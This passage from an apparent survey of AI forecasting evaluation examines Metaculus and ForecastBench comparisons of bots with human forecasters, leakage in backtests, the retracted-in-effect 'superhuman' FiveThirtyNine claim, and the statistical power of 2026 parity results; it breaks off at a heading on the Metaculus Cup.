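Metaculus drew 100 of the spring questions at random for ten Pro Forecasters to answer. The Pros had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots answered in the last hour and a half of those three days, without seeing the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus then compared the forecasts that stood when each question closed. It had chosen a team of ten bots by ranking them on the other 227 questions, so a bot that ranked high through luck would have had to be lucky again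 to help the team against the Pros. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the two teams' results were too close to show which was better, in both spring and summer.

Metaculus also entered 65 bots of its own, mostly to compare models. The bots generally searched the internet, ran a shared prompt of about 30 lines five times, and combined the answers. The prompt asked the model to consider how much time was left, what would happen if nothing changed, and how the question might resolve either way. Because the bots used the same prompt and did not change during the season, differences between their scores mostly reflect the models. Eight pairs of bots differed only in how much reasoning the model did, and in every pair the bot whose model reasoned more scored higher. Metaculus acknowledges that the prompt may suit some models better than others.

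These bots can also show how much other people's harnesses add. The best of Metaculus' bots with a single fixed prompt came 2nd of 96 in the second quarter of 2025, 14th of 134 that autumn and 18th of 173 in spring 2026. Metaculus concludes from this decline that harnesses have improved. But other makers could switch to a newer model during the season, while Metaculus' bots kept the models they started with. Of the ten best-placed makers who answered its survey, nine had used GPT-5.4, whereas Metaculus' best bot ran GPT-5.1, so part of the decline may be due to other makers' newer models.

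The Metaculus Cup ranks people and bots on one leaderboard, and in September 2026 an AI won it for the first time, according to Hindustan Times. Metaculus explained when announcing one of the contests that the forecasting prize depends on scores averaged over time. Averaging scores this way rewards forecasters who keep their forecasts up to date, which takes a bot much less effort than a person.

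### Faulty and related questions

Metaculus annulled 30 of the 327 questions in the spring 2026 tournament, removing them from the scoring. Only one of the 30 was among the 100 questions that the Pros answered, compared with about nine if faults had been equally common in those and the other questions. The Pros discussed their questions for three days, which may have exposed unclear wording in time to correct it.

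Annulment prevents a bad question from distorting the scores, but it may also remove questions where events took a turn the writer had not foreseen, which is where good judgement could matter most. Annulment also gives the organiser power over the result, since Metaculus reserves the sole right to decide how questions resolve.

Wrong resolutions that nobody notices do more harm. Suppose two forecasters give an event 95% and 90%, and it happens. The more confident forecaster's Brier score is better by 0.0075. If the organiser wrongly records that the event did not happen, that forecaster's score is worse by 0.0925. The forecaster would need about 12 similar questions with correct outcomes to make up for the mistake. On ForecastBench, a recorded outcome can also change after the event because the software uses the latest version of the data. If ACLED adds late reports of riots in the Philippines,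 a "No" can become a "Yes".

When questions are related, they provide less evidence than their number suggests. The humans in ForecastBench's 2024 comparison answered about 110 dataset questions, which produced 422 results because each question covered several dates. Someone who misjudges the number of riots over the next 30 days will probably misjudge it over the next 90 as well. A standard formula for the equivalent number of unrelated results is

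n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of results, m is the number in each related group and ρ is the correlation within a group. If 400 results come in groups of four with a correlation of 0.5, they are worth only 400/2.5 = 160 unrelated results. The margin of error is then about 1.6 times as wide as it would be for 400 unrelated ones. Different data series can move together too, as share prices do in a financial crisis. Metaculus gives some related questions less weight, but the same ten bots led the spring tournament without this adjustment.

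With few questions, a single surprise can decide a contest. Metaculus' *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI* lists a question about whether one of its bots would finish in the top 100 of a 2025 forecasting contest. The Pros put the chance at 0.7% because the bots ranked 277th and 299th at the time. The bots' forecast was 81%, partly because they had failed to find their own rankings, and one did finish in the top 100. On the head-to-head scale, the bots' advantage on that question is 100 × ln(0.81/0.007), or about 475 points. In the spring 2026 comparison, which had 99 questions, one such result would have moved the average by 4.8 points, nearly four times the Pros' lead of 1.25.

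### Do the questions test judgement?

A live test produces results quickly only if its questions resolve quickly. Not much changes in a few months, and 67% of the yes-or-no questions in the spring tournament resolved No, so a forecaster who expects things to stay as they are has an advantage. ForecastBench includes dates up to ten years away, but Good Judgment pointed out in April 2026 that the questions resolved so far were mostly short-term dataset questions. Questions with deadlines can distort early results in the other direction, because a question like the one about humans on Mars can resolve early only if the event happens.

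The need for automatic resolution also limits ForecastBench to questions about things that a database or a forecasting platform will record. Its first version included questions about pairs of events, such as whether the S&P 500 would reach a record high and the United States would also enter a recession. Language models did much worse on these than the superforecasters would have done if their forecasts for each event had been combined as though the events were unrelated. The current set of 500 questions no longer includes such pairs. Astral Codex Ten argues that nobody yet knows how far AI forecasters' success on traditional questions carries over to other kinds, such as how one event would affect the chance of another.

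The main dispute over content concerns ForecastBench's market questions, which the Forecasting Research Institute regards as in some ways a better test of human-like forecasting skill than dataset questions. Dataset questions mostly require looking up figures and working out how often something happens, which suits language models. Market questions often require judgement about events with no close precedent. The institute therefore considered it significant when an AI system first ranked above the superforecasters on market questions in 2026.

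Good Judgment objects that some of these are dataset questions "in market clothing", such as the number of casualties in an ongoing conflict or the price of a commodity on a given date. In its reply to the parity announcement, it added two questions the institute had cited, which sports and climate records can resolve: whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

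The objection is stronger for some of these examples than for others. A question that can be resolved from a database can't necessarily be forecast from it. Temperature records help a lot in predicting a warm July, especially once the month has begun. Goal records help less with the question about Messi and Ronaldo, because the answer also depends on injuries, team selection and how far each team advances. Good Judgment gives examples but doesn't count such questions, so it is unclear how much of the AI system's lead came from look-ups. To find out, someone could sort the market questions by how much judgement they require, before the outcomes are known, and score each group separately.

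Good Judgment also complains that developers now know the dataset templates and can prepare for them, whereas the superforecasters first saw them in 2024. This gives the AI teams practice that the humans lacked, though it doesn't reveal any outcomes. The institute has announced new dataset questions, and questions about numerical ranges, for autumn 2026. Good Judgment would prefer a contest in which public and private decision-makers nominate the topics and forecasters keep updating their answers.

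### Registering the forecasts

Results on even good questions prove little if a company can revise its forecasts after the outcomes are known or publish only its successes. Registration prevents both by recording the forecasts, the system and the full list of entries beforehand.

ForecastBench publishes each forecast file a day after the deadline, when even the shortest dataset questions have six days left to run, so nobody can change a forecast later without being noticed. Outsiders can also check the scores, as Dominus did using 2,065 files from 33 rounds. ForecastBench does not accept forecasts from new models for earlier rounds. Publishing the dates of forecasts also helps readers compare forecasts from different sources. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), which sets forecasts from three AI companies beside those of experts and the Metaculus community,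 warns that the dates differ.

A record of the system's version identifies which system earned the score. Most FutureEval entrants can change their bots during a season, so a final score may combine the results of several versions, and the latest may be better or worse than the average. ForecastBench avoids this problem within a round by collecting all the forecasts within a day. But teams don't have to publish their code, so outsiders cannot confirm that entries in two rounds came from the same system.

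Publishing every entry guards against selective reporting. Suppose a company enters 20 systems, each exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. If each has a 5% chance of appearing significantly better through luck, and their errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. ForecastBench lists all qualifying entries, but teams can enter anonymously, so a company could wait for the results and put its name only on the entries that did well. FutureEval limits each user to one bot that can win prizes.

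Organisers can also register their own choices. In 2024, before all the questions had resolved, Metaculus published its method for selecting the bot team. This made it harder to pick a method that favoured one side.

Testing on future events is slow because a developer who changes a prompt has to enter the new version in a new round and wait for new events. FutureSearch (2026) treats live contests as the authoritative test of its bot, which was leading the summer FutureEval tournament at the time of writing. But the company did most of the work behind that ranking on questions that had already resolved.

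## Tests on past events and how the answers leak in

In a backtest, a system "forecasts" events that have already happened. The tester chooses a past date, lets the system search only documents published before then, asks a question about a later event and immediately scores the answer against the recorded outcome. Developers can therefore see within hours whether a change to their system helped.

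Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, asked systems built on eight language models 287 questions as if the date were 1 July 2026. One question was whether the first official estimate of British economic growth in the second quarter would exceed the 0.6% first published for the previous quarter. The second quarter had ended the day before, but the statistics office did not publish its estimate until 13 August. A forecaster on 1 July could not have looked up the answer, so the question was fair. The cutoff in a backtest therefore applies to when information was published rather than when events happened.

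A backtest can also ask a model the same question as of several past dates, even dates before the model existed. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models this way on 230 events, with at least three dates for each event. The models' forecasts improved as events unfolded when they could search the news up to each date, but not when they had no search. Forecasts should follow this pattern if search returns only news published by each date, but the result would mean little if later news also leaked in.

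### Questions that give away their answers

A backtest includes only questions that have already resolved, and that can give away the answer. In 2021 someone could have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She died in 2022, so a test held in 2025 could include the question. But she would have turned 100 in 2026, so a system that knows the test date can deduce that the answer is No, since a Yes could not have been recorded yet. Paleka and colleagues call this logical leakage. They found it in at least 3.8% of a dataset that Halawi and colleagues had built from questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024. One of the affected questions was whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036, which could have resolved that early only as a Yes. In a dataset by Tao and colleagues, the share was at least 10%.

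The remedy is to keep only questions that would be settled by the test date whichever way they turned out. Wang and colleagues give the example of a market question about whether GPT-6 would be released by 30 September 2026. In mid-September a tester could have recorded a Yes but not a No, so the question became usable only in October. This rule excludes most questions with distant deadlines, so the backtest measures mainly short-term forecasting.

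Questions written after the event can leak the answer in a less obvious way. Some researchers have had language models write questions from news articles, which mostly report things that happened. One question in a dataset by Dai and colleagues was whether someone would find a body in a trash can on one particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand, so the question itself suggests that the answer is Yes. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the dataset consists of such overly specific questions, though they call this judgement subjective. This method can also leave out questions that would have been reasonable to ask beforehand. If a company closes early in 2025, the press stops covering it, and nobody generates the question someone might have asked in 2024 about its revenue later in 2025.

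To measure how much the wording gives away, Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on the earlier questions in the dataset and tested it on the later ones, without giving it any documents. The main text reports over 80% accuracy on yes-or-no questions, while the appendix reports up to 80% on questions with four options, where guessing would score 25%. Either way, a model with no information about 2024 got most of the answers right from the wording. It scored much closer to the 50% expected from guessing on yes-or-no questions written by people, with 55% on Metaculus and 59% on Manifold.

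Wang and colleagues reduce this problem by basing many questions on scheduled releases, such as company earnings, and using a fixed rule to set each threshold from earlier figures. They acknowledge that some of their other questions were written with the outcomes visible.

### Search results from after the date

Many developers have relied on search engines' date filters to enforce the cutoff. But websites update pages without changing the publication date, and old pages display new headlines beside the article. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese organisation that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and restricted the results to between January and September of that year. One result, dated 14 January, highlighted the prize.

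In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured how common such leaks are. For each of 393 resolved Metaculus questions, they used Google's date filter to collect about 100 pages supposedly from before the question opened. A language model then rated each page from 0 (no useful later information) to 4 (revealed the answer).

| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
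|---|---|---|
| Pages with information from after the cutoff | 33% | 35% |
| Questions with at least one major clue | 71% | 81% |
| Questions with at least one page revealing the answer | 41% | 55% |

The model's ratings matched people's on about three-quarters of the 134 pages that both rated, and most disagreements were between neighbouring grades. Errors of that size would not change the conclusion that these date filters are unreliable.

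Several of the leaks would be hard to catch automatically. For a question from November 2021 about whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024, Google returned a database page first published in 2017 that listed launches up to 2023. It also returned a 2016 article whose text contained no later information, but the related stories beside it mentioned a launch in December 2023. A page marked as last updated in 2020 mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023. For a question about a war between the United States and Iran by 2024, the filter let through a timeline of the conflict that ran to 2025 and listed no war, which gave away the answer.

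El Lahib and colleagues then measured how leakage affected accuracy on 93 questions for which at least one page revealed the answer. A model given only clean pages had a Brier score of 0.242, almost the same as with no pages. Given only the pages rated 3 or 4, it scored 0.108. This shows how much leakage can help when it occurs, but not how much it improves the average backtest, because the researchers chose questions whose answers had leaked and gave the model the leaky pages without the far more numerous clean ones.

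Even genuinely old pages can leak information through the order in which a search engine lists them. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan", restricting results to before December 2018, and pages about the Wuhan Institute of Virology appeared prominently, although the institute became internationally famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic. A search for "jan 6" restricted to before 2020 returned pages about American politics from at least a year before the attack on the Capitol. Today's search engine probably ranks old pages partly by what later became important. Paleka and colleagues present this as a strong hypothesis but not as proven, since nobody can run the same search on the engine as it was in 2018.

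### Outcomes in the training data

A model may have learned the outcome in training, possibly even if the event came after its published training cutoff. Paleka and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model with a stated cutoff of October 2023, when President Biden had met Xi Jinping in 2023. It answered that there was no public record of a meeting. When they told it beforehand that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly answered 15 November, a date that wasn't announced until 8 November. They caution in a footnote that this may not be leakage, because press reports in October had discussed a visit by Xi and the date could have been a guess.

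Developers can also add facts from after a model's cutoff to the instructions that accompany every request. The instructions for Anthropic's Claude, whose stated cutoff was November 2024, reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025.

If a model has already learned the outcomes, a tester might tell it to ignore them. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* with nine models and about 470 Metaculus questions. The models did much better on questions that had resolved before their cutoffs than on later ones. Telling them to use only knowledge from before 2023 closed 48% of that gap. Asking them to write out their reasoning made little further difference. Models trained to reason at length referred to later events in only about 1% of their written reasoning, yet they had a larger remaining gap than the other models (0.097 compared with 0.067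 in Brier score). A tester therefore cannot rule out leakage by reading a model's reasoning.

### The superhuman forecaster of 2024

In September 2024 the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, announced a forecasting bot called FiveThirtyNine. *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* (Phan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) called it superhuman, arguing that it performed about as well as crowds of experienced forecasters and that such crowds are mostly superhuman themselves. The bot was a simple program built around GPT-4o that searched for news and opinion articles, listed reasons for and against, and produced a probability.

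The evidence was a backtest on 177 Metaculus questions. Phan and colleagues took GPT-4o's cutoff to be October 2023 and restricted the articles by date. They reported an accuracy of 87.7% (±1.4 points), compared with 87.0% for the Metaculus crowd. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the crowd had a slightly better Brier score, 0.0952 compared with the bot's 0.0999. The bot moved ahead, at 0.0934, only after a statistical adjustment that the crowd's forecasts did not receive.

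Critics soon found problems with the search. One of the 177 questions was whether Israel would attack Iran before May 2024. In *AI forecasting bots incoming*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a critic searched Google for "Israel attack on Iran" with results restricted to before October 2023. The first result was dated August 2022 but contained updates from 19 April 2024. The critic later found that the bot's code checked for the date of the last update as well as the publication date, but websites do not always report updates reliably. The bot could therefore have received leaked answers, though the search does not show how often it did.

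Danny Halawi, the lead author of an earlier study of AI forecasting, then ran the bot's code on 324 new questions, all opened after November 2023. The bot's Brier score was 0.195 and the crowd's was 0.141. The bot's error was 38% higher than the crowd's, up from 5% in the original test before the adjustment. Halawi also reported that GPT-4o had information that Mike Johnson had become Speaker of the US House of Representatives in late October 2023. A question in the Metaculus dataset was about this event.

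Halawi published the retest as a series of social media posts, and one participant in the LessWrong discussion wanted someone else to check the result before relying on it. The retest also does not show what went wrong in the original test. The new questions were harder for the crowd too, so the two sets differed in more than their exposure to the training data. But the retest was also a backtest and used the same search code, so any leaks through search should have helped the bot again. The bot still lost clearly, so the superhuman claim failed on the first new set of questions that anyone reported trying.

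Later developers have taken more care. AIA Forecaster's developers reported a backtest score of 0.108, compared with 0.111 for the superforecaster median, and estimated that 1.65% of their search results contained leaks. Even that low a rate can affect many questions, because a system reads many results for each one. If it read 50, and leaks were spread at random, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.9835⁵⁰, or about 56%. Most of those leaks might not reveal the answer, but a few that did could account for a lead of only 0.003.

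### Measuring the leak

Testers usually check a backtest for memorised outcomes by comparing the model's scores on questions that resolved before and after its training cutoff. If it did better on the earlier ones, they suspect it had learned the answers. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, applied this check to five leading models, using only ForecastBench questions that had resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff and splitting them into an earlier and a later half for each model. If the stated cutoffs were right, none of the models could have memorised any of the outcomes, yet four of the five did significantly better on the earlier half.

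Zhang and Stadie attribute this to recency. A model legitimately has more information about the world near its cutoff, and that information goes out of date. Recency and memorised answers can therefore produce the same pattern, and they prove that forecasts and outcomes alone cannot distinguish the two. If a model has a Brier score of 0.10 on questions from before its cutoff, its score without leakage could be anywhere from 0.10 to 1, and adding more questions does not narrow that range.

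This also weakens Li and colleagues' 52% figure, because part of that gap may reflect recency. They did compare two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered the period, scored 0.136, and GPT-5.1, whose data ended earlier, scored 0.204. Using the same questions rules out a difference in difficulty, but DeepSeek-V3.2 also had more recent background knowledge. The finding that instructions fail to remove knowledge is still plausible, but the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

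A model need not remember an answer perfectly to benefit from it. Zhang and Stadie treat a leaked forecast as a mixture of an honest forecast and the true outcome, with a weight w on the outcome. The distance between forecast and outcome then shrinks by a factor of 1 − w, and the Brier score shrinks by its square. If b is the honest Brier score, leakage improves the score by

b − (1 − w)²b = b · w(2 − w).

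Suppose a model that doesn't know the outcome would give an event a 40% chance, and the event happens. Its Brier score would be 0.36. If a vague memory of the outcome moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the score falls to 0.09, three-quarters of the way to a perfect score of 0. If the original forecast had been 95%, leakage could have improved the score very little. Leakage therefore helps most on questions with surprising outcomes, where a good forecaster could otherwise stand out.

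Measuring leakage requires an outside reference, and Zhang and Stadie propose two. The first is the cutoff date. The benefit of recent knowledge should fade gradually, while memorised outcomes should stop at the cutoff, so a sudden worsening of the score at that date suggests leakage. The second is a "clean" model that cannot have seen the outcomes but whose knowledge ages in the same way as the tested model's. Suppose the tested model's Brier score worsens from 0.10 before the cutoff to 0.18 after it, while the clean model's worsens from 0.17 to 0.20 over the same periods. Recency explains 0.03 of the tested model's change, and leakage explains the other 0.05. Adding that 0.05 to the tested model's score on the earlier questions gives an adjusted score of 0.15. The clean model may be worse overall, because the method uses only the changes in its score. But if it is too weak to benefit from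 recent knowledge, the method will count the tested model's benefit from that knowledge as leakage.

Zhang and Stadie tested these methods by planting a leak. They gave two copies of a model extra training text that included news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions. The text was the same for both copies, except that the documents stated the outcomes for only one of them. On questions with no documents, the two copies scored about the same. One document about a question improved the Brier score by about 0.01, 16 documents by 0.04 and 64 by 0.063. The methods detected the leak at the right date but overstated its size, showing a jump of 0.052 at the cutoff when the true average improvement was 0.024. This was partly because 83% of the stated outcomes were No, so the model learned to lean towards No, which worsened its forecasts after the cutoff and made the jump larger. A jump is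 therefore good evidence of leakage, but it is a poor measure of how much to correct for.

Zhang and Stadie applied the methods to leading models and found one clear signal. GPT-5.5's performance, measured relative to forecasts that related models had made in real time, worsened by 0.078 at its stated cutoff of December 2025 (95% confidence interval 0.057 to 0.124). Only 60 questions fell before the cutoff, and a comparison with other companies' models showed a smaller decline of 0.034 that could have been due to chance. Zhang and Stadie call the result a sign of leakage at the cutoff but do not use it to adjust the model's score.

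The audit found no significant leakage at the other models' cutoffs, but it could reliably detect only effects of about 0.05 to 0.11 or larger. In October 2025, the gap between superforecasters and GPT-4.5 on ForecastBench was 0.02. The audit could therefore miss a leak large enough to create or erase a gap of that size.

### How well the remedies work

A frozen archive is the best protection against leaks through search. Wang and colleagues use about 20 million news pages that a crawler captured before 1 July 2026, and the last version of each relevant Wikipedia article from before that date. A page captured before the cutoff cannot contain later news, whatever date it displays. *Hindcast* (2026) applies the same principle to 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments, captured when people posted them. Ye and colleagues rely mainly on publishers' dates for articles, which can be wrong, and use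 the capture date only when those are missing. This is less secure, although they also screen for leaked outcomes.

*Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) argues that a small frozen archive no longer resembles the live web on which the systems will work. It proposes searching the live web instead and filtering out the leaks, but the filter is given the correct answer. Wang and colleagues point out that it once withheld a legitimate forecast of an award nomination, published two days before the announcement, because the forecast matched the outcome. Removing good predictions makes a system look worse than it is.

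A filter can also make a system look better. Paleka and colleagues note that an article may have pointed to the wrong outcome before its publisher updated it. A forecaster at the time would have read the misleading version, but the filter removes the article, which makes the question easier.

Wang and colleagues combine their archive with live pages that a language model has screened without seeing the question or the answer. The model withheld 16% of about 300,000 pages. Wang and colleagues then had 3,087 pages reviewed more carefully and found 14 that the first review had passed even though the pages disclosed later information. That is under 0.5% of the pages reviewed, but the share of questions affected could be higher, as with AIA Forecaster. The careful review may also have missed some leaks.

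The ranking problem remains if a current search engine orders the pages in an archive. FutureSearch built an archive of saved pages but ranked them using live Google results, and acknowledged that this might introduce bias. Paleka and colleagues recommend a search model from before the test date, or a simple method that matches words and gives more weight to rare ones. Wang and colleagues use word matching with statistics calculated only from documents before the cutoff. These methods may find fewer relevant pages, so a backtest that uses them may underestimate a system that will have better search in practice, but for most purposes this is safer than overestimating it.

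Leaks through training are harder to prevent. Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a buffer of a few months after the model's stated cutoff, or using only events from after its release. Using only events from after the release rules out these leaks as long as the developer doesn't change the model later. But developers now release models sooner after their cutoffs and replace them faster, so a long buffer leaves few questions, all of them short-term. Testing a model trained only on old text avoids the problem, but we learn little from it about the models people use.

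Most of the models that Wang and colleagues tested came out after 1 July 2026, so the test relied on the models' stated cutoffs. As a check, the researchers had the models answer without search, and concluded that none appeared to know the outcomes. The best model scored 55 on the Brier Index, where answering 50% to everything scores 50. That rules out extensive memorisation but not slight leakage. Under Zhang and Stadie's formula, a model that would otherwise answer 50% to everything would score 55 if leakage moved each forecast a tenth of the way to the outcome.

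### The limits of a clean backtest

Even if every remedy worked, the system could still have improved by adapting to one set of past questions. Developers backtest so they can try many versions, and the best version's score will be partly due to luck. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing on several separate periods with different starting dates, so that one election or financial crisis does not affect all the results. All 287 questions from Wang and colleagues have the same starting date.

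Training a model on past questions can also leak answers. A model that learns who won an election can easily "predict" who won the primaries before it. Putting the training questions in date order prevents this, but the model then practises predicting only the near future, because it has always just learned what happened shortly before. A higher score after such training may reflect better judgement or more knowledge of the period, and only testing the model on events from after the training period can show which.

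Backtests are more useful for comparing versions of a system than for measuring how good it is. If a leak helps two versions equally, the better one may still score higher. *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that several developers who backtested with strict cutoffs also did well in live contests. It adds that bot makers who did not backtest have remained competitive, so it is unclear how much backtesting contributed.

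Backtests pose a further problem for claims that an AI surpasses people. People can't be fairly tested on past events because they remember what happened, and limiting them to an archive wouldn't remove that knowledge. The tester has to use whatever forecasts people recorded at the time, under whatever conditions they worked. Wang and colleagues' only human baseline was the Polymarket price, which was available for 54 of the 287 questions.

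## Comparison with the best human forecasters

ForecastBench and FutureEval are live tests that compare AI systems with human forecasters who have already proved accurate. In 2026 neither test found a statistically significant difference between the best AI systems and these forecasters. That summer an AI system also won a forecasting contest open to everyone.

### The parity result of July 2026

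The claim that several AI systems had "likely" reached parity with superforecasters is based on p-values. A p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if the two sides were equally accurate. Researchers usually conclude that a difference is real when the p-value is below 0.05. The Forecasting Research Institute reported p-values of 0.41 for the highest-ranked system, from Cassi AI, 0.16 and 0.15 for two submissions from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind.

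All four p-values are well above 0.05, so the institute could not rule out that these systems were as accurate as the superforecasters. The p-value of 0.41 for Cassi's system is not the probability that it is as accurate as the superforecasters. The Google DeepMind system's one-sided p-value of 0.14 means that it scored about one standard error worse than the superforecasters, which could easily happen if it really were less accurate.

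The announcement drew most attention for Cassi's system ranking above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. Other AI systems had drawn level on dataset questions in May, and by July 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard. Dominus, who writes under a pseudonym, calculated confidence intervals for the market scores in August. Cassi's adjusted score was −0.0220 (95% interval −0.0403 to −0.0055) and the superforecasters' was −0.0173 (−0.0354 to −0.0016), where lower is better. Cassi's lead was 0.0047, with a margin of error of about ±0.024 if the errors in the two scores are unrelated. That margin is five times the lead, so Cassi's system could be clearly better or clearly worse than the superforecasters on market questions.

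The institute made many of these points itself, warning that many of the confidence intervals overlap substantially, that rankings may shift as more questions resolve, and that the results fit parity better than AI superiority. It added that the superforecasters last made forecasts in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time. It promised a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 but does not appear to have published results yet.

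### A human baseline from 2024

The superforecasters' score comes from 39 people who forecast in a single round in July 2024. Karger and colleagues gave each of them nine days to forecast 20 questions. An average of eight people forecast each question, and every question had at least three forecasters.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work, responded to the claim of parity by saying that the superforecasters had been "working largely alone, with minimal updating". It cited randomised trials in which teams of forecasters consistently outperformed individuals. Good Judgment says its clients typically get at least 16 superforecasters per question, people assigned to challenge the forecast, and updates as news arrives. "Largely alone" is somewhat overstated, because Karger and colleagues added a group stage about halfway through the nine days. But the superforecasters still had fewer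 colleagues and less time than in a commercial project, which probably made them look less accurate than they can be.

Superforecasters have probably not become much better or worse since 2024, though they now have better tools. The age of their forecasts still matters because they and the AI systems answered different questions, and on market questions the two can be compared only through the market price. The superforecasters beat the prices of 2024 by 0.0173, and Cassi's system beat later prices by 0.0220. If prices have become more accurate since 2024, perhaps because traders now use AI, Cassi's system had the harder task and the comparison understates its ability. The comparison overstates its ability if newer market questions are easier to answer by looking up data. Only a new round in which both sides answer the same questions can settle this, and Good Judgment fears that even that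 will be of little use if the superforecasters work under the same conditions as before.

Good Judgment reports that language models have not equalled superforecasters in its work for clients, but concedes that the sample is small. It also pointed out in July that Metaculus's Pros had led the bots in every published season "by a large margin". Within six weeks, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) published the spring results, which made that claim out of date.

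### A score that fell while the forecasts stayed the same

In April 2026 the superforecasters scored 80.3 on the Brier Index for market questions. By August their score had fallen to 75.6, although they had made no new forecasts. The index's formula includes a constant, the average difficulty of the market questions. Dominus traced the fall to this constant, which rose by 36.9% as harder questions were added.

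| Superforecasters, market questions | 9 April 2026 | 10 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted score (lower is better) | −0.0173 | −0.0173 |
| Constant | 0.0562 | 0.0769 |
| Sum of the two | 0.0389 | 0.0596 |
| Published index (higher is better) | 80.3 | 75.6 |

The drift doesn't affect the ranking on a given day, because every entrant gets the same constant, but it makes comparisons between dates misleading. With the constant removed, the best AI's adjusted score improved between April and August from about +0.002, slightly worse than the market, to −0.022, while the humans' score did not move. The published figures make it look as if AI barely improved and the humans became much worse. The best AI system's published score was 75.8 in April, according to Good Judgment, and 76.6 in August.

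The constant also affects the size of a gap when it is expressed as a percentage. In April Good Judgment converted the index back into Brier scores and said that the best AI's error was about 50% larger than the superforecasters'. With August's constant, the same two adjusted scores would have given a figure of 33%. The difference between the adjusted scores is about 0.02 with either constant, so it is the better figure to quote.

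### Ten bots against ten professionals

Metaculus avoids the problem of old forecasts by having its Pros answer new questions each season, at the same time as the bots. The table shows the bot team's average head-to-head score, which is negative when the Pros did better. The figures come from Metaculus and, for summer 2026, from Wilson. The summer interval is approximate and is calculated from Wilson's two-sided p-value of 0.935.

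| Season | Bot team's score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.0 |

The first four seasons show no trend, and Metaculus points out that the bots' true score could have been −15 throughout. But between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026, their score rose by 18.8 points. This is about four times the standard error of the change, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The scores on individual questions also varied less than half as much in spring 2026 as they had a year earlier. This suggests that the two teams' forecasts had become more alike, although more predictable questions could have had the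 same effect.

The summer score (−0.26) is closer to zero than the spring score (−1.25), but it is weaker evidence that the teams are equal because its interval is wider. The change between the two scores is too small to be meaningful.

Most of the Pros still outperform the bots individually. In spring, nine of the ten Pros ranked above every bot on the questions that both groups answered. In summer, Wilson reports, Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten. The gap between the Pro team and teams of bots was much smaller, probably because combining forecasts helped the bots more. The Pros had less to gain because they had already read and discussed one another's forecasts. In spring, the best single bot scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Adding weaker bots made a team worse. A team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored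 −12.08, so only a team of bots chosen for their record comes close to the Pro team.

The Pros also outscored the bots on 64% of the spring questions, but counting wins is a poor way to compare forecasters because it rewards overconfidence. Suppose events of a certain kind happen 90% of the time, and one team forecasts 95% while another forecasts 90%. The first team wins nine questions in ten by 5.4 points each but loses the tenth by 69 points, so its average score is about two points per question worse. Metaculus found a milder version of this pattern in spring, when many of the bots' wins were by larger margins than the Pros' wins.

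The result also varied with the type of question. The bots trailed by 2.51 points on the 63 yes-or-no questions, the only kind in ForecastBench, and by 5.02 on nine multiple-choice questions. They led by 3.47 on numerical ones. Metaculus warns against giving these figures much weight because there were so few questions of each type.

### How much 99 questions can show

Metaculus says its spring result "should not be confused with a tie". The margin of error was about 3.6 points, so the Pros' true lead could have been nearly five points.

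A test's power is its chance of detecting a real difference. The standard error in spring was about 1.8 points, so the Pros would have needed a lead of about three points for a statistically significant result in a one-sided test at the 5% level. The table shows how often 99 such questions would produce a significant result, depending on the Pros' true lead.

| Pros' true lead | What the bots would have to forecast, every time 75% was right, to fall that far behind | Chance of a significant result |
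|---|---|---|
| 1.25 points | about 68% | about 1 in 6 |
| 3 points | about 64% | about 1 in 2 |
| 5 points | about 60% | about 6 in 7 |

The test was therefore good at detecting large differences but not small ones. In 2024 and early 2025, the Pros' lead was mostly large enough to detect. Now that the gap has narrowed, a test of the same size will usually find no significant difference, even if one exists.

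Margins of error shrink with the square root of the number of questions. To reduce the margin from 3.62 points to one, Metaculus would need 3.62² ≈ 13 times as many questions, or about 1,300. At 99 questions a season and three seasons a year, that would take more than four years. The bots would change so much in that time that the average would not accurately describe any of them. Asking all 1,300 questions in one season would avoid this, but the Pros would have to answer about 13 times as many.

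Showing that two forecasters are equal requires an equivalence test. The tester decides in advance on a margin within which a difference is too small to matter, then checks whether the whole confidence interval falls inside it. The test conventionally uses a 90% interval, which in spring ran from about −4.3 to 1.8. The bots and the Pros would have passed with a margin of five points but failed with a margin of three, so a tester who chooses the margin after seeing the data can get either result. Neither the Forecasting Research Institute's p-values nor Metaculus's come from equivalence tests.

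### How an AI won the Metaculus Cup

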